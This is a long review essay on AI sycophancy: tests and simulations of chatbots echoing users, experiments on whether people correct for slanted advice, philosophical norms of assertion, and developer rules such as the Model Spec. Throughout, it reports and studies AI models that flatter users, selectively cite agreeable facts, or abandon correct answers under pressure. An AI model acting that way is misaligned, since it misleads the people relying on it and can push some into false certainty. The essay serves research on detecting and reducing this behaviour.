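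*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) puts the asker's opinion and a passage of text in the same prompt. The two support different answers, neither of which is the model's first answer, so the model's reply shows whether it kept its own answer, followed the asker or followed the passage. But the passages are deliberately false, so a model that rejects one because it knows the facts counts as stubborn.

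To decide between pleasing and overrating, a test would also need cases in which the two predict different things. Suppose a model has answered A:

| What the model then learns | If it pleases the asker | If it overrates opinions | If it weighs them well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker believes it is B | Moves to B | Moves to B | Moves a little towards B |
| The asker hopes it is B | Moves to B | Stays at A | Stays at A |
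| The asker believes it is B but is nearly always wrong | Moves to B | Moves away from B | Moves away from B |
| The asker believes it is A, but a good textbook gives B | Stays at A | Moves to B | Moves to B |

Researchers have run versions of all four cases, but on different, mostly small models. The frontier models in Shapira and colleagues' study usually followed the better source, as in the last row, while the small models shifted toward the answer the asker hoped for. Running all four cases on the same current models, with equally firm initial answers, would show which fault each model has.

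Such a test should report resistance and uptake as two separate numbers, because a single score can hide a bad result. If the score were the rate at which a model follows trustworthy sources minus the rate at which it follows askers, Sonnet 5 would score 20 and Opus 5 would score 6. Sonnet 5 would score higher even though it adopted an unsupported opinion nearly four times in five.

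## Whether askers can correct for it

An asker who knows that an assistant's answers lean towards her view by a steady amount can correct for the lean. But if the assistant sometimes just repeats her view, she can't recover the assessment it never gave her. Similarly, someone who knows that her bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high can subtract the two kilos, but subtraction won't help if the scale sometimes sticks at whatever weight she had guessed. Theorists have modelled both faults, and experimenters have tested how well people correct for them.

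### A perfect reasoner in a long conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes's theorem. She wants to know, say, whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50 percent. In the first version she assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

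1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are safe, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately.
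4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted the users who at any point became 99 percent confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Each fact changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so to reach that confidence she would have to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. At π = 1, it happened in half the conversations, because the chatbot ignores the facts and users become certain of whichever opinion the early rounds happened to favour. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

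False claims alone don't explain this. When the chatbot made random claims instead of agreeable ones, fewer users went wrong at every value of π above zero, because one false claim didn't make the next more likely.

Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50 to 70 percent for real models, based on SycEval. That is probably too high, since SycEval's overall rate also counts cases where a model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* notes that SycEval found changes from right to wrong in only 14.7 percent of cases.

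Real conversations show some of the same feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the chat logs of people with delusions, many of whom thought the chatbot was sentient. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Logs like these show how a spiral develops, but not how often ordinary users experience one.

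### Why neither remedy is a cure

Chandra and colleagues then tested a chatbot that can't say anything false. It can still choose which of its two facts to mention, but the choice matters only when the facts support different conclusions, which happens 48 percent of the time. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the number still rose with π.

Suppose the chatbot always picks the more agreeable fact. A user who voices the falsehood will hear a fact that supports it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent from an impartial chatbot. A user who voices the truth will hear support for it 84 percent of the time. If the user is more than about 29 percent confident of the truth, the facts she hears will tend to raise her confidence in it, but below that they will tend to lower it. If she hears three more misleading facts than accurate ones at the start, her confidence in the truth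 falls to 23 percent, and the next fact is more likely than not to mislead her again.

The other remedy, telling the user how the chatbot chooses its replies but not its value of π, helped a great deal. A user whose chatbot nearly always agreed with her soon noticed, stopped believing it and stayed near 50 percent. But the risk remained significantly raised when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Such a chatbot is honest often enough to be worth listening to, and she has to judge its honesty from the same replies that may be misleading her.

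Combining the two remedies also left some risk. For an informed user, a sycophantic chatbot that could state only facts was more dangerous than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder than fabrications to distinguish from an honest sample.

The remaining risk is small, however. If someone starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of her source, probability theory implies that she will reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 conversation out of 99, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots. But anyone who is 99 percent confident should expect to be wrong occasionally, whoever she talks to. An informed user loses more by failing to learn. If her chatbot is very sycophantic, she avoids delusion only by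 staying at her starting odds, like the asker in the echo calculation whose assistant always agrees.

Real people may also fail to act on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

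### Examples that fit the asker's guess

Batista and Griffiths wrote *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* about a chatbot that supplies examples instead of opinions. The asker has some evidence, d₀, and picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot then gives her an example, d₁, that it has drawn from her hypothesis instead of from the world, and she updates as if it came from the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, her belief in any hypothesis h doesn't change:

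average of P(h, given d₀ and d₁) = P(h, given d₀)

The examples turn up exactly as often as the asker already expected, so they can't correct her beliefs. But they can still make her certain. Suppose 100 askers are all 60 percent confident of one hypothesis and 40 percent confident of its only rival. If they all talk to such a chatbot for long enough, about 60 will become sure of the first hypothesis and 40 sure of the second, so their average confidence in the first will still be 60 percent.

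They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were in it, and the chatbot gave them new sequences that obeyed the true rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits that guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

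| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot in the last row did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. With random sequences, most people still missed the rule, but their confidence fell sharply. A fifth chatbot was told to flatter people but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to have been what kept people from finding it.

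Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Discovery rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree between people who saw sequences that fitted their guess and people who saw sequences that conflicted with it. About 16 percent of those who saw random sequences dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The ordinary chatbot's responses also may not reflect a tendency to agree, because, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

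Nobody told the participants how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have corrected for its choices. An asker who knew how it chose them would be right to give the confirming examples no weight. That would keep her from becoming overconfident, but she still wouldn't have found the rule.

### A slanted assistant that narrowed disagreement

The best evidence that people can correct for an AI's sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each of them ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing savings between a bank account and shares, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking to an AI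 for about three minutes. By default, their first message to the AI stated their leaning.

The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised did so. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between those who decided without it. If people had taken the slanted selection of arguments at face value, their choices should have ended up farther apart. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though most of these changes were too small to be statistically significant on their own.

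Random noise, which can also push people towards the middle, doesn't seem to explain this result, because the AI made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The AI also made people more confident, as the ordinary chatbot had in the number puzzle, but here their confidence was better justified.

The result contradicted most experts' predictions. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 percent had predicted that a sycophantic AI would make choices diverge. They had just answered a survey question about how sycophantic they expected the AI to be, which may have encouraged that prediction.

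In a third group of conversations, the AI was instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. It was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and it left the gap about where it would have been without any AI. The ordinary AI had narrowed the gap, so the extra sycophancy removed that benefit. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other AI models, all of them favoured supporting arguments, but about three quarters were less slanted than the ordinary version in the experiment.

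### Subtracting the slant

To explain the result, they describe askers who expect to hear a slanted answer. The AI has its own estimate s, and shifts it by an amount β in the direction of the asker's leaning. An asker who expects an average slant of β̄ subtracts that amount and then combines the result with her own estimate. If she gives the corrected advice a weight of w, and two askers' estimates start out a distance G apart, the AI changes the distance by:

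w × [2(β − β̄) − G]

When askers expect the right amount of slant, β equals β̄ and the distance always shrinks. Suppose one person expects a building job to take 10 weeks and another expects 2, while the AI's own estimate is 5. With a slant of 2 weeks, it tells the first person 7 and the second 3. If both know about the slant, they both recover the 5. The table assumes they give the advice and their own estimates equal weight.

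| | Person who expected 10 weeks | Person who expected 2 weeks | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Slant of 2 weeks, both correct for it | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Slant of 2 weeks, neither corrects | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Slant of 4 weeks, neither corrects | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

The third row of figures is a problem for their explanation. In it, neither person corrects for the slant, but the two still move closer together because a slant of 2 weeks is small compared with their disagreement. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that people discount agreeable advice. They may have learned something from advice whose slant was too small to make it useless.

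Conlon and Schwardmann also found some evidence for discounting. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which would make sense if experience teaches people how slanted it is. But regular users may also converge more because they trust AI more and give its advice greater weight. The results for the more sycophantic AI suggest that people didn't adjust quickly to an unfamiliar slant.

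The explanation also assumes that the slant is a fixed amount added to an honest estimate. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic reply replaces the honest one, so the user has no honest estimate to recover. This is the main reason the two theories differ on what an informed asker can achieve. She could ask the question twice, pretending to hold the opposite view the second time. With a fixed slant, she would hear 7 weeks and 3 weeks, and the average would be the AI's own estimate. An assistant that echoes people would say "yes" both times, which would expose the fault but not answer her question.

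Even a fixed slant does some harm if askers don't know its size. In Conlon and Schwardmann's formula, advice deserves less weight the more its slant varies. An asker who switches between assistants, or whose assistant changes with an update, therefore has to give the advice less weight than she would if the slant were large but constant.

### Whether people discount agreeable answers

To correct for sycophancy, people have to trust agreeable answers less, but most experiments suggest that they trust them at least as much as other answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants read about or discussed personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a friend, and an AI either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received approval felt 25 to 62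 percent more in the right and were 10 to 28 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only agreed with them.

These experiments concern approval of people's conduct rather than claims of fact. Someone who hears that she was right to skip a wedding can't look up the answer, and she may want support more than information. Cheng and colleagues also compared the approving AI with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They had no neutral AI and no group that used no AI. They explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

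In one experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit warning. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, some of them under a banner that read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The warning made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but it didn't measurably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

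The warning may have had a small benefit, since the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in people's sense of being right. But participants mostly did not adjust their opinion of themselves, even though they had good reason to discount the chatbot's approval and did lower their opinion of the chatbot. A person can acknowledge a defeater for a belief and still hold the belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because people who saw the warning still felt just as understood and cared for. If so, warnings might work better for questions about tax or ferry times, where those feelings matter less.

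Some people distrust the wrong assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, one participant kept a mistaken theory after the less sycophantic chatbot disputed it, and rated that chatbot unreliable. Others who used the sycophantic one blamed its poor help on their own failings, such as asking uninformed questions. Some people do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who complains that the chatbot always accepts corrections, adding "I'm not always correct." Other users in the same discussions welcomed the agreement.

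In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. In separate tests with factual questions, it was right 82 percent of the time after a user had repeatedly challenged it, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. But people in the discussions trusted it less than the ordinary version and found it less respectful, and it was more likely to lower their confidence. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

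People don't want unlimited agreement, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

### Checking only the surprises

An asker who doubts an assistant can look up its answers elsewhere. The natural way to save effort is to check only the surprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this habit can produce sycophancy.

In their economic model, a company advertises how accurate its AI is, perhaps on mathematics. The asker has a question about something else, such as tax, on which the AI may be less accurate. She can judge this only from its answers. The company can't improve the AI's accuracy on tax, but it can choose how the AI turns its estimates into answers. It wants those answers to look like those of an AI as accurate as advertised, and it doesn't otherwise benefit when the AI agrees with her.

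If an asker checks all answers equally often, an AI's best way to seem well informed is to exaggerate rather than flatter her. A source with excellent evidence relies on it and will often report something far from what people expected. A source with poor evidence should stay closer to the common expectation, so to pass for the better source it has to make bolder claims than its evidence justifies.

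Checking reduces this exaggeration but never eliminates it. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the weaker AI gives its own evidence a weight of 0.3, and the advertised one would give it 0.97. Suppose the weaker AI's honest estimate is 10 units from what the asker expected. If she never checks, the company's best choice is to have the AI report an estimate 18 units away. The company's best distance falls to 11.9 if she checks a quarter of all answers, and to 10.6 if she checks every answer.

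The result can reverse if she checks surprising answers more often. A check tends to hurt the weaker AI even when it has reported honestly, because its estimates are usually farther from the truth. She checks answers close to her expectation less often, so the company gains by moving answers towards it. In another example with the same two weights, she almost never checks unsurprising answers and checks the most surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85 percent of the AI's estimates and exaggerates the rest.

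The asker in this model knows the company's policy and reasons correctly about it, but she doesn't know which AI she is dealing with. If she knew it was the weaker one, she could work back from its answer to the honest estimate, because the policy never reverses the order of the AI's estimates.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) reaches a different conclusion about reputation, and explains why a newspaper might slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs. The crucial difference is that the newspaper answers a yes-or-no question. Suppose readers think there is an 80 percent chance that a minister is innocent. They would expect a perfectly informed newspaper to report that he is innocent 80 percent of the time, but an honest newspaper that is right 75 percent of the time to do so only 65 percent of the time, because some of its mistakes contradict them. A report of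 guilt is therefore a sign of the weaker newspaper, which can improve its reputation by agreeing with its readers.

This also offers a more charitable explanation of why people trust sources that agree with them. If readers think they are equally likely to have either newspaper, a report of innocence should raise their confidence that they have the better one to 55 percent, and a report of guilt should lower it to 36 percent. Someone who is usually right therefore has good reason to be wary of a source that contradicts her, but it is a mistake to judge an assistant this way if her opinion was evident before it answered.

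The two theories also differ on the remedy. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth, and they present some supporting evidence from the news media. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, more checking doesn't make an AI honest, and checking only surprising answers can make it sycophantic. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any AI company behaves this way. But it gives askers a reason to check some of the answers they already agree with, and without checking those, they also wouldn't notice an AI echoing their beliefs.

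### Why the findings differ

| Study | Length of conversation | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues (simulation) | 100 rounds | An impartial chatbot | Certainty of a falsehood | More common |
| Batista and Griffiths | 3 rounds | Random examples | Finding a rule | Less common |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply, or 8 turns | A disapproving AI | Views of one's own conduct | More self-righteous |
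| Conlon and Schwardmann | About 3 minutes | No AI | Choices | Closer together |

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the benefit of having an AI at all, while Batista and Griffiths measured the loss from having one that confirms guesses. Both effects can be real, because an AI that presents more arguments for the asker's side than against it can still tell her things she hadn't considered. She may do better with it than alone, but might do better still with an impartial one.

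Conversation length also matters, but it explains less. In the simulations, nobody can become 99 percent certain of a falsehood before the twelfth round. Participants in the choice experiment typically received four or five replies, too few for a full spiral. Four agreeable replies could still have started one, since they would take a trusting user from 50 to about 84 percent certainty, but the experiment found no sign of this on average.

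Reporting only users' average belief can also hide a minority who become certain of a falsehood. Even in the simulations, a chatbot that is sometimes impartial leads more users to the truth than away from it, so their average belief would still improve.

The subject of the conversation probably also matters. Many of the tasks in the choice experiment paid people for good decisions, and few touched on how they saw themselves. In the conflict experiments, people gained nothing by being accurate and risked some of their self-respect. Conlon and Schwardmann think that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is involved. Factual questions can belong in either group. A question about a tax bracket resembles the paid tasks, but a question about whether a diet works may be closer to the conflict experiments if the asker has recommended it to all her friends.

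None of these studies compared people who had long conversations with an AI about factual questions to people who had no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants over time, but it measured how people felt about human company, not whether their beliefs were true.

The missing experiment would use questions with known answers on which people already hold opinions, some right and some wrong. It would randomly assign participants to four groups: one without an assistant, one whose assistant never sees their opinion, one with an ordinary assistant, and one with the same ordinary assistant who are also told how often it has been measured to defer to the user's opinion on such questions. Participants would answer the questions several times over several weeks, recording their confidence each time.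 To distinguish reliably between a 1 percent and a 2 percent rate of false certainty, researchers would need roughly 2,300 people in each group.

The askers in such an experiment would also have to be real people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), when people talked with a model, sycophancy on either side led to more on the other. When an AI played the user, the model became less sycophantic as the simulated user became more so. An experiment with simulated askers could therefore miss the feedback it was designed to detect.

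If the people who were given the measured size of the ordinary assistant's sycophancy did better than those who used the assistant without that figure, that would show askers can correct for sycophancy when they know its size. If they still did worse than the people whose assistant never saw their opinion, the difference would measure how much of sycophancy's effect they couldn't correct for.

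## Which rule of assertion a model should follow

Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a speaker may assert something. If one of them already forbade speakers to fit their assertions to their hearers' opinions, AI would not need a separate rule. Two hypothetical models help test whether any of them does.

An asker thinks that a bridge opened in 1932 and happens to be right, but both models have evidence that favours 1931. The flatterer still rates 1931 as more likely but says 1932 to please her. The pushover comes to rate 1932 as more likely because she keeps insisting on it without giving reasons, and then it says 1932.

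### The knowledge norm

The best-known rule is Timothy Williamson's, that one must assert something only if one knows it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains, he compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to do so. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, sets out Williamson's three arguments:

- It seems wrong to say "My ticket didn't win" on the strength of the odds alone, even if it is true. The knowledge norm explains why, since odds alone don't give the speaker knowledge.
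- "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true. Nobody could know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.
- People respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", which takes for granted that the speaker does know.

Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, gives the lottery argument little weight, because even some defenders of the norm see nothing wrong with such claims. He relies more on ordinary conversation. People use "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" to ask for the same thing. Someone who can't answer says "I don't know" to either question, and someone who is unsure adds "I think".

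Both models break the knowledge norm. The flatterer doesn't believe what it says. The pushover does, but only because a stranger kept repeating it, which isn't enough for knowledge even if the stranger is right.

But the norm restricts only flat assertions, so it lets a model that knows something say it flatly to people who agree and add "I think" for people who don't. The model would still assert only what it knows, but its expressed confidence would depend on what the asker appears to believe.

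### Weaker norms

Matthew Weiner's truth norm requires only that an assertion be true. He points out that people properly make predictions without knowing that they will come true. On its own, this norm permits the flatterer's assertion, since the bridge did open in 1932. Weiner responds that anyone who must say only what is true also needs evidence for it, and the flatterer's evidence was against that date. Critics may still feel that this misidentifies what the flatterer did wrong.

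Jennifer Lackey's norm requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, whether or not she believes it, so the creationist teacher can properly teach evolution. The flatterer breaks this norm because it wasn't reasonable to believe 1932. The pushover also breaks it if the asker was a stranger with no special knowledge. If she had been the bridge's archivist, it might have been reasonable to take her word for it.

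Graham (2023) argues in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that the rule people actually enforce on one another requires neither knowledge nor truth. Much of the evidence about this rule comes from a story by John Turri. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory mistakenly lists one. Turri asked people whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Over 80 percent said no, compared with 3 percent when the inventory was right.

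Graham objects that "should" can be about success instead of permission. A chess player should avoid a losing move, even though the rules allow that move. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore told people that Maria had already answered, and asked whether she should have said what she did. This time 77.5 percent said yes. When Reuter and Brössel asked whether she was "permitted" to say it, nearly 77 percent said yes.

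Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that people are merely excusing Maria. People do sometimes confuse an excuse with permission. When a driver speeds because a mechanic's mistake made her speedometer wrong, about half of people deny that she did anything incorrect, but over 90 percent agree that she broke a rule inadvertently when offered that answer. Marsili and Wiegmann offered Maria's supporters a similar choice, and 90 percent said she had broken no rule. With different wording, about a quarter chose the excuse.

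Graham concludes that the best assertions express knowledge but that permissible ones need less. This helps defend an assistant that repeats a misprint from a good timetable. It doesn't obviously help the pushover, who gave in to pressure, whereas Maria trusted an excellent record. In an experiment closer to the pushover's case, the inventory would show that Maria doesn't own the watch, and she would agree with a guest who insists that she does.

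Graham's evidence also leaves open whether people require justification or only sincere belief. A rule that required only sincere belief would permit the pushover's answer, since the pushover believes it by the time it answers.

### Whether assertion needs its own norm

Greenberg thinks assertion has no special norm. To assert something sincerely is to act on a belief, and people shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs, whether they are speaking or catching a ferry. The ordinary rule against deception covers insincere speakers. On this view, the flatterer deceives the asker, and the pushover acts on a faulty belief. Herman Cappelen goes further and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, denies that "assertion" picks out any type of act that people perform.

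Greenberg's view suits assistants that act as well as speak. An assistant that books a nine o'clock ferry because the asker insisted on that time makes the same mistake as one that tells her the ferry leaves at nine for the same reason.

| Norm | The flatterer, who is right by luck | The pushover |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Forbids the answer | Forbids it |
| Truth | Allows it, unless the speaker also needs evidence | Allows it if true, with the same proviso |
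| Reasonable to believe | Forbids it | Forbids it, unless her opinion was good evidence |
| Belief | Forbids it | Allows it |
| No special norm | Forbids it as deception | Forbids it as acting on a faulty belief |

### What the norms leave out

None of these norms mentions what the hearer believes about the question. Sanford Goldberg's comes closest. Its strictness depends partly on what the people talking could reasonably take one another to believe about their needs and the quality of the available information. If an asker and an assistant both assume that the assistant has looked up the ferry times, it should have done so. But this affects how much support an answer needs, and gives the assistant no reason to move towards the asker's view of when the ferry leaves.

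A ban on fitting answers to what the asker appears to believe must therefore either follow from the norms or be added to them, and part of it does follow. If a model tells one person that the bridge opened in 1931 and another that it opened in 1932, at least one answer is false and so breaks the truth and knowledge norms. If the model had the same evidence both times, it also breaks a norm of justification. Only the belief norm could permit both answers, because the two askers might have persuaded the model of different things.

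The norms don't imply the full invariance rule, however. Suppose the archivist tells the model that the bridge opened in 1932, and the model learns it from her. All the norms then permit the model to say 1932, even to her. They come closer to supporting the proportion rule, since whether the pushover did wrong depends on how much the asker's opinion was worth as evidence. Someone who wants the model to ignore even good opinions needs a separate reason, such as the value of an independent check.

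The norms also never require a speaker to answer. They only restrict what speakers assert, so a model could answer people who agree with it and say "I can't help with that" to everyone else without breaking any of them.

### What developers require

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant that, by default, it should not mislead people, either by saying something untrue or by withholding something that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This rule goes beyond the philosophers' norms for single assertions and should rule out the one-sided replies about fasting.

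Developers and users can override the rule only with explicit instructions. For example, a novelist can ask for invented statistics, but a hopeful tone in a question doesn't count as a request for a hopeful answer.

Since February 2025 the Model Spec has also had a rule against sycophancy. On objective questions, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with her. The part about phrasing resembles the invariance rule. But the word "solely" means an assistant may still change its stance because her opinion is evidence, as the proportion rule allows.

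A rule about fairness raises the same issue. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. In its example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem that earns 5 out of 5 under the name Mike must also earn 5 under the name Maria. A student's name is irrelevant to a proof, but defenders of the invariance and proportion rules disagree about whether an asker's opinion is irrelevant to an answer.

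In August 2026, OpenAI revised the document to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules. In announcing the new document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic wrote of "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold". Honesty in the ordinary sense would stop the flatterer but might not stop the pushover, who sincerely reports a belief it should never have formed. A developer therefore also needs a standard for how models form beliefs.

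In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues came close to supplying one when they suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. If a model gives the right date to a neutral asker and the wrong one to an insistent asker, it could evidently have done better, so its mistake looks negligent. But the standard covers only falsehoods, so it doesn't apply to the flatterer, who said something true.

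Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their developers' own rules, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. OpenAI had prohibited sycophancy two months earlier.

### Six cases

The invariance, proportion and separate-report rules often agree. The table compares them where they don't as well as where they do.

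| Case | Invariance rule | Proportion rule | Separate-report rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A groundless error | Works | Works | Works, with nothing to add |
| Something only the asker can observe | Leaves out useful evidence | Works | Works |
| A real expert | Works as a second opinion | Works as a final estimate | Works as either |
| A bare "are you sure?" | Works | Works, if the model barely moves | Works, with nothing to add |
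| A claim of expertise that nobody can check | Safe, but underrates real experts | Depends on a guess | Works, if the asker is honest with herself |
| A contested moral question | Works | Gives little guidance | Works for the facts |

**A groundless error.** An asker thinks that people use only 10 percent of their brains. People repeat this claim because they have heard it, and would do so whether or not it was true, so her belief has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Under all three rules, the model should tell her that the claim is a myth. The rule that calls for a separate report would not add a second, identical assessment, because it requires the model to say only what her view changes, and here it changes nothing.

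**Something only the asker can observe.** A woman asks whether her cat is ill. The cat is eating normally and has no obvious symptoms, but she has lived with it for ten years and thinks something is wrong. Suppose the chance of illness is 10 percent based on the description alone, and that owners are three times as likely to think something is wrong when their cat is ill as when it is well. Her belief then raises the odds of illness from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25 percent chance, which might be enough to justify a visit to the vet.

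Under the invariance rule, the model would say 10 percent. The rule's defenders can reply that the model should ask her what has changed. If she realises that the cat has stopped jumping onto the bed, the model can use that fact without giving weight to her opinion. This is good advice, but it doesn't help if she can't say what she has noticed. If the model gives a separate report, it tells her that the description isn't alarming and that her unease is a reason to have the cat examined.

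Suppose a hospital's system identifies the asker as a radiologist. The model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The radiologist, who is right nine times in ten, thinks it is a scar. If a tumour and a scar were equally likely beforehand and her errors are unrelated to the model's, the combined odds of a tumour are 4/1 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31 percent.

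The better figure depends on how it will be used. If the radiologist wants a second opinion, 80 percent is better, because combining the 31 percent with her own view would count her opinion twice. But a surgeon who reads only the model's answer, and never hears from the radiologist, needs the 31 percent figure. Each rule suits one of these readers, so a model that doesn't know who will read its answer should give both figures.

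Even a bare "are you sure?" may be weak evidence that a model's answer is wrong. Suppose a model's answers are right 90 percent of the time, and people ask "are you sure?" after 20 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. When someone asks, the model's confidence should fall from 90 percent to about 82 percent. It should switch to another answer only if people were more than nine times as likely to ask after a wrong answer as after a right one. A defender of the proportion rule can therefore be as firm as anyone in condemning a model that changes its answer here.

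The knowledge norm helps a model word its reply when a user asks "Are you sure?" The question may be a request for certainty, which the norm doesn't require, so the model can admit some doubt and keep its answer. If it says "I apologise, I was wrong" when it was right, it has made a new, false assertion.

Whatever rule it follows, a model may check its work and change its answer if it finds a mistake. But if it checks only when people doubt it, doubters will get better answers than everyone else, which is a small problem for the invariance rule. The rule's defenders could treat "are you sure?" as a request to check, which anyone can make regardless of what they believe, but they should also want the model to check important answers even when no one has doubted them.

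A user says she is a pharmacist, which nobody can check, and that she thinks two medicines are safe together. The model's evidence gives a 90 percent chance that the combination is dangerous. Suppose real pharmacists are right about such things 95 percent of the time, and other people are right half the time.

Under the proportion rule, the model has to guess how many such claims are genuine. If half are genuine, it should say 77 percent, and if one in ten is, it should say 88 percent. A suitably suspicious model will hardly change its answer, as defenders of the rule can point out, but it will also give almost no weight to the real pharmacist's knowledge, which was their complaint about the invariance rule.

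A separate report works better because the asker knows whether she is a pharmacist, even though the model doesn't. The model can tell her that the published evidence points to danger, but that the judgement of a pharmacist who has checked this combination herself could outweigh it. But someone determined to take the medicines may tell herself that she qualifies. When a mistake could kill, a developer may reasonably prefer the invariance rule and have the model send everyone to the prescriber.

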